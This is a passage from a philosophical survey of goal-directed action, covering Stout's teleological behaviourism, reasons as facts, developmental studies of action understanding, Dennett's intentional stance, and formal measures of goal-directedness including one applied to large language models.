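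The reasoning goes forward to the end and then back to the means. Stout points out that the mechanism need not follow the same order, just as lightning does not have to follow the steps of a theory of lightning. Its results only have to match those of the reasoning. He can therefore say that an action depends on what is rational without saying that the agent arrived at it by reasoning.

Stout thinks that an action can have a physical explanation and still happen because it should. For example, when someone releases gas in a room and a sensor on the far side registers ten molecules, we can explain the reading by diffusion, which depends on pressure and air currents, or by the paths of the individual molecules. Stout thinks that both mechanisms are real and do not compete, because they are not independent of each other. He says the same of a practical reasoning mechanism and the nerve cells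 that make it up.

### What the mouse's turn has to track

Three mice in a maze could all turn left when the cheese is on the left and the way to it is open, even if one always turns left, another heads towards the smell of cheese, and the third takes whichever route leads to the cheese. We can tell them apart by rearranging the maze, letting each mouse explore it, and then seeing which way it goes.

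| Arrangement | Always turns left | Follows the smell | Tracks the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on the left, left path open | Left | Left | Left |
| Cheese on the right, right path open | Left | Right | Right |
| Cheese on the left, left path blocked, long way round from the right | Left | Left | Right |

Only the mouse that tracks the route responds to which of the available turns would get it to the cheese. Neither the position of the cheese alone nor where left turns have led before determines which turn that is. For the turn to count as action, the process must also cope with a new tunnel or a barrier low enough to climb. Stout thinks no finite set of rules could specify how to achieve an end in every situation.

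A mechanism can still fail, as when we close a door out of the mouse's sight and the mouse turns the wrong way. Stout asks whether the right result would follow if we improved the conditions without changing the mechanism. He contrasts a person's pancreas with a diabetic who manages his own blood sugar. If someone is about to inject a strong glucose solution, the best response may be to release insulin now. The pancreas will not do so until after the injection, and improving its working conditions would not change this. A diabetic might also fail to prepare, but making the danger apparent to him could be enough to get him to act. Likewise, if the mouse turns right once it has seen the closed door, its earlier failure doesn't count against it.

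Much animal behaviour fails this test. Stout observes that a nesting bird would go on sitting on its egg even if a radiator would incubate it better, however good the evidence. He says computerised heating controls fail too. They do the wrong thing when someone opens a window beside a temperature sensor, and only a new program would correct this, which Stout thinks would make them a different mechanism.

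A real mouse probably would not meet Stout's standard. Suppose that turning right today would earn it twice as much cheese tomorrow. No evidence we could give it would get this across. Stout allows each system its own range of means, so he need not expect a mouse to work a combination lock, but a mouse can turn right. He also refuses to let the designers of the heating controls exclude situations that the controls handle badly. By the same rule, the mouse's turn is not an action. Relaxing the rule for the mouse would seem to give the heating controls some claim to act as well, though a weaker one. It might be better to treat sensitivity to reasons as a matter of degree, particularly since Stout acknowledges a worry that his standard requires even people to be omniscient.

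### Why the reasons are facts

In *Internalising Practical Reasons*, Stout (2004) returns to the example of a trip to buy milk, arguing that going to the shop is justified by the fact that it sells milk, not by the shopper's belief that it does. A belief can occasionally be a reason in its own right. In Jonathan Dancy's example, a climber avoids a cliff because his belief that it is crumbling would make him nervous and more likely to fall. But normally a climber would avoid the cliff because it is crumbling.

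Similarly, the rules of football require a referee to blow the final whistle when ninety minutes are up, not when he believes they are, so an early whistle is a mistake even if he thought time was up. On Stout's view, to say that the referee believes ninety minutes have passed is to say that his process of acting works on that assumption. The belief is not one of the things the process responds to.

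Bernard Williams argued that an external fact can never explain an action by itself. He reasoned that there might be a reason for Owen to join the army whether or not he felt moved to, so something psychological must also be needed to explain why he joins. Stout replies that Owen can act on the same fact in one situation and not in another, and that the fact is a motivating reason only when it explains what he does. Something about Owen may distinguish the two situations, but it doesn't follow that this is a further reason on which he acts.

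Michael Smith holds that facts justify actions and attitudes cause them. The fact that the shop sells milk justifies going there, while my belief and desire cause me to go. Stout objects that this splits action into two stages. Reasoning first produces the attitudes, and the attitudes then produce movement by a merely causal step in which reason plays no part.

This is a good objection to a theory on which a belief and a desire merely set off a movement. It is less convincing if attitudes keep guiding the movement, as Searle required. A woman who finds the road to the shop closed will form a new belief and take another street, so her reasoning continues while she walks. Stout could reply that on Smith's view each step is still only an effect of her latest attitudes. But the same seems true on Stout's own view if we describe her process of acting in enough detail.

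### Attributing beliefs and intentions

Stout does not dispute Davidson's claim that beliefs and desires cause actions. He even accepts that an action is intentional if and only if an intention causes it in a non-deviant way, but he objects to using this last claim to explain what purposeful activity is. Causalists explain purpose in terms of the causal explanation of action, which they explain in terms of beliefs and intentions. Stout starts with explanation by external reasons, uses it to explain purpose, and only then explains beliefs and intentions.

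Stout's causes also differ from Davidson's. He thinks a fact can help to explain an effect without producing it, just as the distance between two bodies helps to explain the force between them although gravity pulls them together. Dancy asks whether the fact that one person owes another a favour could cause a body to move. Stout agrees that it could not, but he thinks it could still figure in a causal explanation of why the body moved.

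Stout illustrates his order of explanation with a story about a creature called the Blob, which appears in a garden and crawls towards a bowl of milk. Each time it gets close, you move the bowl. The Blob goes to a patch of bamboo, breaks off a long stem, and returns by a roundabout route. When you next try to move the bowl, it jabs you in the shins and then drinks the milk. You know nothing about what is inside the Blob, but you would say that it was trying to get the milk. He adds that the Blob's behaviour must really depend on what would get it the milk, and not just *seem* strategic.

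On Stout's account, a mouse believes the left path is open if its behaviour responds to other facts, such as where the cheese is, in the way that would be rational if the path were open. We often have to find out what a person intends before we can tell whether he did something intentionally. This is consistent with the account, because his intention depends on how he would act in many other situations.

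### Is the account circular?

Stout thinks his opponents are the ones who argue in a circle. In his view, it is circular to attribute to a person whichever beliefs and desires would make his behaviour rational, and then say that the behaviour is rational because it fits them. Someone who wants to be warm and believes that lighting a fire will warm him has a reason to light one, but someone with the same belief who wants to light a fire does not thereby have a reason to get warm. Stout argues that beliefs and desires cannot explain this difference if we attribute them only by assuming the correct pattern of reasoning.

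Stout's own account would be circular if it relied on a notion that already involved agency, and the notion of a means may be one. The sun's radiation can heat a stone, but we would hardly call it a means, apparently because nobody controls it. Stout admits that his whole account would fail if a means had to be something an agent could do. He therefore lets a system of practical reasoning count any processes as possible means, such as the movements of a robot arm. If a real mechanism works as that system describes, the movements turn out to be potential actions. A system could also count lightning strikes as means, but no real mechanism would work as it describes.

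The notion of an end causes more trouble, because Stout insists that the end must itself be justified. Cheese is good for a hungry mouse whether or not the mouse has desires, but nothing justifies Davidson's man in giving in to his urge to drink a can of paint. Stout holds that when someone is mistaken about what is good, the good still explains the action, "with a certain kind of error allowed for". We might say that the man's behaviour results from a process that works as if drinking paint were worthwhile, and check this by hiding the can to see whether he looks for another. This avoids circularity, since the test doesn't assume that he has a desire. But it weakens the claim that actions happen because they *should*, because no fact about what is worth doing explains why he is after paint, even though facts about where the paint is can explain which cupboard he opens.

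### Actions and evolved functions

If anything that happens because it is useful is purposeful, evolution might seem to be full of purposes. Stout answers with the example of a police identity parade. A witness has said that a mugger was six feet tall, so the police choose only men of that height. Their procedure explains why the parade contains tall men, but not how Robert Jones, one of those men, came to be six feet tall, which is due to his genes and diet.

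Natural selection similarly explains why black moths become common where pollution has darkened the trees, since predators find them harder to see. Being black helps moths survive there, but its usefulness doesn't affect how an individual moth becomes black, so the moth doesn't turn black in order to hide. On Stout's reasoning, selection doesn't act for an end either, because it responds to whether being black is useful, not to whether selection is a good way of making moths black.

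### Behaviourism and two readings of Stout

Stout calls his theory of mind "teleological behaviourism". A crude behaviourist says a person is angry because he behaves angrily. A better version says a person wants to stay dry if he has a disposition that produces staying-dry behaviour, so he can want this even when it isn't raining. The usual objection is that a theory of causes and dispositions cannot account for rationality. On such a theory, for instance, it would be hard to distinguish a belief about a tree from a belief about the molecules that make it up. Stout hopes to meet this objection by identifying mental states through behaviour that occurs because it is rational. He rejects Millikan's appeal to evolution because natural selection works through survival and reproduction, whereas people have many other goals.

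Rachlin (1999), in *Philosophical behaviorism*, welcomed the book as support for psychologists who study overt behaviour. In his reading, it treats beliefs and desires, like a rat's lever presses, as interactions over time between overt behaviour and its overt consequences. He concludes that these psychologists are better equipped to study the mind than those who claim to study it directly.

This goes further than the thesis. Stout says that claims about mental states are claims about the *mechanisms* that determine behaviour. He also denies that reacting to past results is enough to make a system teleological. The neural networks of his day adjusted themselves in response to success and failure, but he says they were still not teleological because they didn't work out in advance what was best. A rat that presses a lever only because pressing has been rewarded, or a mouse that merely repeats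 successful turns, would fail to be teleological for the same reason.

Butterfill proposes a compromise in which Stout and Davidson explain two different kinds of purposive action, and he thinks philosophers are wrong to treat their accounts as rivals. Stout's account would cover what people do without being aware of any reason, and Davidson's would cover what they do because they are aware of one. Stout would probably not accept this limit on his account. He agrees that agents must have mental access to the reasons for which they act, but he thinks this can be access to the facts themselves.

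### Must the process contain information about the reasons?

Suppose the cheese is behind a wall. If the mouse's turn depends on where the cheese is, the cheese must affect the mouse before it turns, perhaps through its smell or what the mouse remembers from exploring. So something in the mouse must vary with the position of the cheese. An internalist will say that this inner state really explains the turn. Altering the state would make the mouse turn the other way even if the cheese stayed where it was, and moving the cheese would not change the turn unless it also changed the state.

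Stout's adding computer suggests a reply. The computer must store "3" and "5", and if we altered what it stored, it would print a different number. But it still printed "8" because someone typed "3" and "5", and the stored numbers are part of how it adds. In the same way, the mouse's inner states help to explain how its turns come to depend on the position of the cheese, but the mouse need not be turning in response to those states.

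This shows that a state can be causally necessary without being a reason. Such a state also doesn't have to represent the goal. For example, a map of the maze doesn't have to mark the cheese as the goal. The mechanism doesn't have to follow the steps of practical reasoning either, so it might turn the map into a route without any part that represents reaching the cheese.

An internalist can make a stronger case by asking what working something out in advance requires. When the left path is blocked, a mouse may reach food by a long detour it has never used. Stout himself suggests that we could bring machines closer to real purpose by giving them "internal trial and error processes" and devices that test hypotheses. It is hard to see how a system could try out a route internally unless something in it stood for the route and where it led. So anything that meets Stout's standard may have to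 represent the outcome internally.

Stout is not a pure externalist by Woodfield's test, because he does not think that outward behaviour settles whether something has a purpose. A mechanism might only seem to respond to reasons. He can therefore accept that agents need inner representations in order to work, but not that having a goal *consists* in having one. He suspects that we can describe a machine's states as representations only if the machine already works teleologically.

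The devaluation experiments give this suspicion some support. Experimenters infer that a rat represents its food from how its pressing changes when the food loses its value, so they rely on the rat's sensitivity to whether pressing is worthwhile. An internalist could reply that this sensitivity is only our evidence for the representation. But to show that the representation comes first, he would have to say what makes a state in the rat's brain stand for getting the food without mentioning the state's role in the rat's pursuit of it.

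## Explaining an action by the agent's situation

Asked why a woman is running down the street, someone may answer that her bus is leaving. This answer mentions no belief or desire, yet in everyday conversation we would usually accept it as complete. On Stout's theory, the bus's leaving can explain the run because the process that produces the run adapts to what is worth doing. Other philosophers agree that facts about an agent's situation explain actions, but don't adopt his account of that process. They disagree about whether such explanations are causal and what role beliefs and desires still play.

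### Roth on particular acts

Abraham Roth's 1999 paper "Reasons Explanations of Actions: Causal, Singular, and Situational" takes up Davidson's challenge about acting for a reason. George Wilson had tried to meet the challenge by starting from the idea that a person does one thing *in order to* do another. According to Speaks, in *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, Davidson would probably regard this as an early stage of a causal theory rather than a replacement for one. Roth objects, according to the summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, that the relation Wilson identifies can explain only general facts, whereas a reason often has to explain a particular act.

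Suppose the woman often runs for her bus, and running generally serves her aim of getting to work on time. One freezing morning she also has a reason to run to get warm, and she runs. The general fact about her running is true whichever reason she acted on that morning, so to explain that particular run, we need something that connects one of the two reasons to it. As with Davidson's poisoner, a cause could make that connection.

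Judging by his title, Roth agrees with Davidson that explanations by reasons are causal. Calling them singular also departs little from Davidson, who thought we can know that one event caused another without knowing a law about events of those kinds. A follower of Davidson would find "situational" harder to accept if it means that the agent's circumstances belong in the explanation in their own right. Davidson makes what Stout calls the internalist shift, so for him the departing bus explains the woman's run only through her belief that it is departing.

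In "Entitlement to Reasons for Action" (2017), Roth says that the reasons for which I act are normally my own, and that my representations of goal states and the means to them guide what I do. But he argues that another person's reason can sometimes explain my action before I have made it mine by representing it for myself. In such cases I am *entitled* to the other person's reason. He makes the related claim that people who act together must each be able to act directly on another's intention, much as they act on their own.

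Suppose two people are carrying a sofa. The woman at the back turns left because the man at the front has a reason for going through the kitchen, though she neither knows nor asks what it is. If Roth's view covers this case, the man's reason explains her turn. An agent would then not always have to represent the goal that explains her action, though somebody would. A defender of inner representations can reply that the woman does represent a simpler goal of her own, which is to go wherever the man goes. That goal explains why she follows him, but not why they are going through the kitchen.

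### Reasons as facts

Dancy and Maria Alvarez reject the idea that the reasons for which people act are states of mind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Justification, Motivation, Explanation*, Alvarez distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative reason favours an action. A motivating reason is what the agent takes to favour the action and acts on. An explanatory reason helps us understand the action, whether or not it justified the action or motivated the agent.

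Most philosophers agree that normative reasons are facts, in a broad sense that covers anything we can refer to with the words "the fact that". Until fairly recently, most also assumed that motivating reasons were mental states.

Dancy thinks that there is only one notion of a reason here, which we use to answer two questions: whether there is a reason to do something, and what someone's reason for doing it was. One reason can answer both. Alvarez gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, and this may also be the government's reason for introducing it. If motivating reasons had to be mental states, nobody could ever act for the very reason that favours an action. (The government might instead tax the drinks because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar ones, and then the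 two questions have different answers.)

If this is right, beliefs and desires are not usually the reasons for which we act, contrary to Davidson's view, but they may still matter in other ways. The woman probably wouldn't run for the bus if she didn't think it was leaving. If she is wrong about the bus, we may have to explain her run by the fact that she *believed* it was leaving. Her desires may also determine which facts are reasons for her.

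Whether a person's desires determine which facts are reasons for them matters to the question of goals. The fact that the bus is leaving is a reason for the woman to run, but not for a man at the stop who is waiting for a friend. Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle would explain the difference by what would be good about her catching the bus, while those in the tradition of Hume would say that catching it serves something she wants. Alvarez notes that desire-based accounts can more easily explain how reasons move people, but are harder to reconcile with moral reasons, which seem to apply to us whatever we want. On a desire-based account, the fact about the bus is a reason for the woman because of her desires. So someone can accept that reasons are facts and still hold that an agent without desires has no goals.

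The claim that reasons are facts also leaves open whether they explain causally. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, describes Davidson as arguing that a mental event or state causes the action, and that explanations by reasons are therefore causal. Some causalists accept this conclusion without accepting that the reason is a mental cause. The woman may have seen the driver closing the doors and started to run. The bus's leaving would then explain her run causally, and her seeing the doors close would be part of the causal connection but not her reason.

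Sandis (2019), in *Are Reasons Like Shampoo*, doubts that there is a single notion of a reason. He argues that philosophers expect a reason for action to meet several incompatible requirements. If he is right, "the bus is leaving" and "she thinks the bus is leaving" may be good answers to different questions, and arguing about which of them is *the* reason would be pointless. We could still ask what makes it true that she is running to catch the bus rather than to get warm.

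### Infants and the jumping circle

Some psychologists think that people understand actions in terms of facts and goals before they understand beliefs. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) describes experiments in which infants watched a computer animation of a small circle that repeatedly approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle. Once the infants were used to this, the experimenters removed the rectangle. The small circle then either made the same jump, with nothing to jump over, or went straight to the large circle.

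Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer at the jump, which psychologists take as a sign that it was unexpected, even though the infants had been watching the small circle jump and had not seen it take the straight path before. They seem to have expected it to reach the large circle by the shortest path available rather than repeat its earlier movement.

Csibra and Gergely explain this by a principle of rational action, which says that a goal explains an action only if the action appears to be the most justifiable way of reaching that goal in the circumstances. To apply the principle, an infant has to relate the movement to its end state and to any obstacles, all of which the infant can take from its own view of the scene. The infant doesn't have to suppose that the circle wants anything or believes the rectangle is solid, although adults often describe such animations that way. In another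 study, the experimenters removed every cue that the shape was alive or an agent, such as movement it started itself, and infants still interpreted its movement in terms of a goal.

Csibra and Gergely compare two answers to the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" refers to what comes after the crossing. "It wanted to be on the other side" looks like a causal explanation because it refers to something that comes before. But we judge this second answer by asking whether wanting to be on the other side would justify crossing, not whether the chicken could have crossed without wanting to be there. They suggest that we first work out a goal that makes sense of the behaviour, then place a representation of that goal in the agent's mind and call it a desire. They suggest we do the same with the relevant facts and call those representations beliefs.

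They hypothesize that explanation by beliefs and desires extends an earlier kind of explanation, much as mathematicians extended the real numbers by adding imaginary ones. Someone who has learned about complex numbers doesn't have to treat every real number as a complex number whose imaginary part is zero, and someone who understands beliefs doesn't have to attribute a true belief to an agent every time she explains an action. She does need to attribute beliefs when the agent is mistaken or pretending, because then no fact would justify what he does.

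Csibra and Gergely admit that their experiments can't rule out that infants attribute desires to the circle. Infants might also use the facts as a shortcut for the agent's beliefs, which are usually true. Csibra and Gergely therefore proposed testing children with autism, who have a specific difficulty with tasks that require attributing mental states. If understanding goals requires attributing mental states, these children should also have trouble with the jumping circle. Csibra and Gergely expected them to have no trouble, but nobody had yet done the experiment.

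### Three-year-olds and the moved toy

The psychologist Josef Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler find a similar way of thinking in older children. Their evidence, as Peters (2019) explains in *Teleology and mentalizing in the explanation of action*, comes from the false-belief task. A child watches a girl put a toy in one box and leave the room. While she is away, someone moves the toy to a second box. The experimenter then asks where the girl will look when she returns. Three-year-olds consistently choose the second box, where the toy is. At about four, children usually start to choose the first box, where the girl thinks it is.

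Perner and Roessler draw attention to what the three-year-olds get right. The children expect the girl to look in the one place where she would find her toy, rather than, say, under the kitchen table. This suggests that they predict her behaviour from what she has good reason to do. They must also understand that she wants the toy, but Perner and Roessler think this may amount to no more than seeing that it would be good for her to find it. At about four, children become able to see what would look reasonable from her perspective. Perner and Roessler think even this does not require attributing a belief to her, because the child may simply work out what she would have reason to do if the toy were still in the first box.

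Perner's notion of a goal is more demanding than Csibra and Gergely's. Peters explains that Csibra and Gergely use the engineers' notion, while Perner and his colleagues follow Aristotle and take a goal to be something good. The engineers' notion seems to fit the infants better, since it is hard to say what would be good about touching a large circle.

The three-year-olds may have a notion of belief despite their answers. A child who attributed beliefs to people, but assumed that everyone's beliefs were true, would also choose the second box. Experiments that measure where infants look have found some understanding of false beliefs at seven months, though Peters notes doubts about whether such findings can be replicated.

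### Peters on how adults explain actions

Perner and his colleagues claim that adults, too, usually explain actions by facts and attribute mental states only in special cases. Perner and Esken give the example of Bernhard, a baker who gets up at 3 a.m. because his bread has to be ready by 7. Perner and Roessler add that someone who remembers a 2 p.m. staff meeting checks the time to decide whether to leave, rather than looking for evidence of what time he believes it is.

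Peters replies that we may explain other people's actions differently from how we decide what to do ourselves. He also proposes an "intelligibility test". It sounds fine to say that a woman is running toward a train because that is the way to catch it, and very odd to add "but she doesn't believe it". Peters infers that the original explanation already implicitly attributed the belief to her.

This inference is doubtful. It would be just as odd to say that a match lit because someone struck it, but that there was no oxygen. Yet we can explain the flame by the striking without thinking about oxygen. The oddness shows that the woman would probably not be running for that reason if she lacked the belief, and Dancy and Stout could accept that. It doesn't show that the explanation is *about* her belief. O'Brien (2018), in *Action explanation and its presuppositions*, draws a similar distinction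 in arguing against causalism. She holds that when we explain an action by what made it rational, we presuppose that the agent's psychological states caused it, but this causal role is not part of the explanation. Similarly, "because the bus is leaving" might presuppose the woman's belief without offering it as the explanation.

Peters also relies on studies by Bertram Malle, Joshua Knobe and their colleagues, who asked people to explain a wide range of behaviour. In five of the studies, with more than 700 participants and 6,000 explanations, the researchers distinguished "reason explanations", which attribute a belief or desire to the agent, from explanations that cite things like personality or upbringing. On average, reason explanations made up 80 per cent of people's explanations of their own behaviour and 60 per cent of their explanations of other people's.

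These figures may count against Perner less strongly than they seem to, because Malle and colleagues classified "Jane called her husband because she was late for dinner" as a reason explanation, along with "because she thought she was late for dinner". They reasoned that the first also gives something Jane believed, although it doesn't say that she believed it. Explanations that didn't mention the mental state were more common than those that did. Perner could count many of these as support for his view, and Peters has to rely on the intelligibility test to rule that out.

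Peters has a better argument, based on differences in how agents and observers explain actions. In six experiments, people explaining their own actions gave more reasons than people explaining someone else's. Observers more often cited the agent's background or character, saying, for example, that John did not vote because he is lazy. Peters argues that we would not expect this difference if we looked for the same public facts in both cases. Perner might answer that it is hard to know how things look to a stranger, but Malle and colleagues found that observers gave no more reasons for the actions of people they knew well. The difference shrank when the experimenters asked observers to make the agent look good.

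However, explanations like the one about John are also a problem for other views. His laziness is not a fact that counts in favour of staying at home. It is also not a belief or desire from which he reasoned, so it isn't a primary reason in Davidson's sense. About 40 per cent of observers' explanations were of this kind, so neither facts that favour an action nor the agent's beliefs and desires cover all the explanations people give of what others do.

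Peters accepts that thinking about goals, and about which facts favour an action, may be an important *part* of attributing mental states. This is close to Csibra and Gergely's view that whenever we explain behaviour by a desire, we rely on working out what would justify that behaviour.

### What studies of explanation can show

These studies can show which concepts people use to explain actions, and how early and how often they use them, but not whether the explanations are true. The infants expected the small circle to head for the large one by the shortest path, but the small circle was only a shape whose movements someone had programmed. Neither Davidson nor Stout would say that it jumped in order to reach anything.

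Someone can also give a true explanation without understanding what makes it true, as a person who knows no electronics can say why Stout's computer printed "8". Similarly, a three-year-old may be right that a girl went to a box because her toy was in it. This explanation may be true because the girl had a certain belief and desire, even if the three-year-old has no idea what a belief is. Conversely, even if adults mentioned beliefs in every explanation they gave, beliefs might still only make people aware of the facts that are their reasons.

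The studies are more relevant to claims about our *concept* of a goal. Woodfield said that our core concept of goal-directedness involves wanting. If infants can tell what a shape is heading for before they have any notion of wanting, then people can think about goals in at least one way without thinking about desires. Woodfield could reply that this is not yet the adult concept. He could also reply that the infants did take the circle to want something, and Csibra and Gergely's experiments do not rule that out.

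## Goals as the best prediction of behaviour

The infants who watched the jumping circle seem to have used a goal to predict where it would go next. Daniel Dennett bases a theory of goals on this kind of prediction, which he calls the intentional stance. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and goals if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour across a wide range of situations. The circle did badly by this standard, at least in the film where it kept jumping after the rectangle was gone.

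The main alternative to the intentional stance is the physical stance, which predicts what a thing will do from its make-up and the laws of physics. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two stances using examples from Dennett. Newton's laws already explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its path unexplained. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict much the same thing. The intentional stance is clearly better for a computer that plays the board game go. Orseau and colleagues mention the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program. To describe its workings, we would have to list a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, but we can say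 in a few words that it wants to win.

That network plays well even when it only reacts to the position on the board, without searching ahead. So on Dennett's view, a system can have a goal without planning.

### Real patterns

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the intentional stance as a pragmatic strategy with no metaphysical implications. This is right about adopting the stance, since we can try it on any system without assuming anything about what the system is really like. But Dennett also claimed that when the stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires.

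In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern in data is real if there is a shorter way to describe the data than listing every item. Imagine a record of where a mouse was at each second during a hundred trips through different mazes. We could list every position, or say that the mouse took the shortest open route to the cheese, and then list the exceptions. If the second description is much shorter, the record contains a pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Someone who could calculate the path of every particle in the mouse would predict each turn correctly but still miss what the hundred trips have in common.

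Dennett can say that goals depend on interpretation without saying that we make them up, because observers choose which descriptions to try but not how well they fit. He can also explain why some attributions are silly. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that the best way to do so is not to move. This description is consistent with the lectern's behaviour, but it predicts nothing that we didn't already know.

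On Wright's theory, the mouse that lightning creates at the junction does not at first have the goal of getting the cheese, because it has no past successes to explain its turn. For Dennett, it has that goal from the start, because we can predict its movements as accurately as the original mouse's by supposing that it is trying to get the cheese.

Dennett also does not require a state inside the mouse that stands for the cheese. Something in the mouse must explain why it is so predictable, and that may turn out to be an inner representation, but he leaves that question to neuroscientists. The devaluation experiments still matter to him because they show which rats we can predict by assuming they press the lever to get food they like.

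### A measure of prediction

Dennett did not say how reliable the predictions must be. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns his idea into a measure of how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The paper represents the goal as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes.

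Real agents make mistakes. If we predicted that the mouse would *always* head for the cheese, a single wrong turn would refute us. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that an agent with this goal could achieve, from the worst to the best. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in every other respect. (A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation.) The policy then builds in an assumption about the agent's goal and competence and nothing else. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, entropy being a measure of randomness:

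$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{*}\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

π is the agent's actual policy, *U* is the utility function, and Π with the subscript *U* is the set of policies described above. *D* stands for each decision in turn, Pa for the information the agent has when making it, and |dom(*D*)| for the number of actions available. The first logarithm is higher when the goal-based prediction gave more probability to what the agent did. The second is the score for guessing at random. The formula averages the difference between them over the agent's actual behaviour, using the policy in the set that best predicts that behaviour.

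In the paper's simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row, sees cheese to its left or right with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. Suppose that the mouse heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. With a single decision, each policy in the set heads for the cheese with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

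where β says how strongly the utilities affect the choice. The policy that best predicts this mouse also heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, which requires that *e*^(2β) = 4, so β is ln 2. The average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing scores ln ½, or about −0.69. The difference is 0.19, which matches the figure that MacDermott and colleagues give. The same calculation works for other mice.

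| How often the mouse heads for the cheese | Score of the best goal-based prediction | Score of guessing | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80 per cent of the time | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

We can read these numbers as amounts of evidence. If a mouse heads for the cheese on all 20 trials, that result is about a million times (2^20) as probable under the best goal-based prediction as under guessing. If it does so on 16 of the 20, the ratio is only about 47. More evidence can build up over a longer task, so scores can be higher.

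In the last row, a mouse that never goes near the cheese gets the top score for the goal of getting it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident, and that consistent failure is as unlikely as consistent success. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than chance. Without that change, a high score shows that the cheese matters to the mouse's decisions, but not whether the mouse is trying to get it.

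### Agents and devices

Guessing is a weak rival. A robot that turns right whenever it meets a wall is also much more predictable than chance, and so is a marble in a bowl. Six years earlier, Orseau and colleagues had given the goal a stronger competitor. They compared two ways of explaining a sequence of movements. One treats the system as an agent that is pursuing some goal, perhaps with occasional errors. The other treats it as a device that follows a rule from inputs to outputs. If each is equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

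$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

where *M* with the subscript *g* is the probability that the goal explanations, taken together, gave to the observed movements, and *M* with the subscript *d* is the probability that the device explanations gave to them.

One test of this method used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could respond only to the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which still allowed about 10 to the power of 14 different rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent explanation by about 900 to one. They favoured the agent explanation even more strongly when the triangle took 66 steps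 to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest path had only 36. That balloon was hard to reach, so a simple rule was unlikely to lead there.

Bennett said that we should reject an explanation by goals when a single mechanism explains everything a system does. Orseau and colleagues make this a matter of degree by attaching a probability to it. For example, the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" fits the movements of the wall-following triangle better than any of the four goals, though an observer might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

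The probability depends heavily on which explanations are compared. On one path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, changed course before it got there, and went to the green one. The device explanation was much more probable if agents could have only one goal each, but the agent explanation was much more probable once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the device explanation had a probability of 92 per cent, although neither explanation predicted the movements well.

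The devices raise a similar problem. If a device can be any computer program, then one possible device is a program that works out the best route to the cheese and follows it. If we can describe something as an agent, we can then also describe it as a device, and the description only has to be slightly longer to include a program that pursues goals. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the program's running time as well as its length, or adjusting the comparison to the observer's own knowledge and computing power. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective. Dennett would probably not mind, because he recommends the intentional stance to creatures like us, who cannot calculate what every particle will do. But it means that two observers with different resources can reach different verdicts about the same mouse without either making a mistake.

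### Allowing for what the agent can do

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may do its best to find the cheese and usually fail. Its score on MEG will be low, but it seems wrong to conclude that it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully. (A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text, like those behind chatbots.) Their formula is

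$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of ability}-\text{random performance}}$$

A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance. For example, a model might have to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the model could average 18 given its measuring skill, and it actually averages 16.5, it scores 0.5.

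To find out what a model can do, Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the parts separately. In the tower task, the model had to choose two blocks, and the blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by a random amount, typically a tenth of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors in that test to simulate which two blocks it would choose if it measured as carefully in the tower task. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions it also had to build the towers, while the program replaced some of its moves with random ones and interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia.

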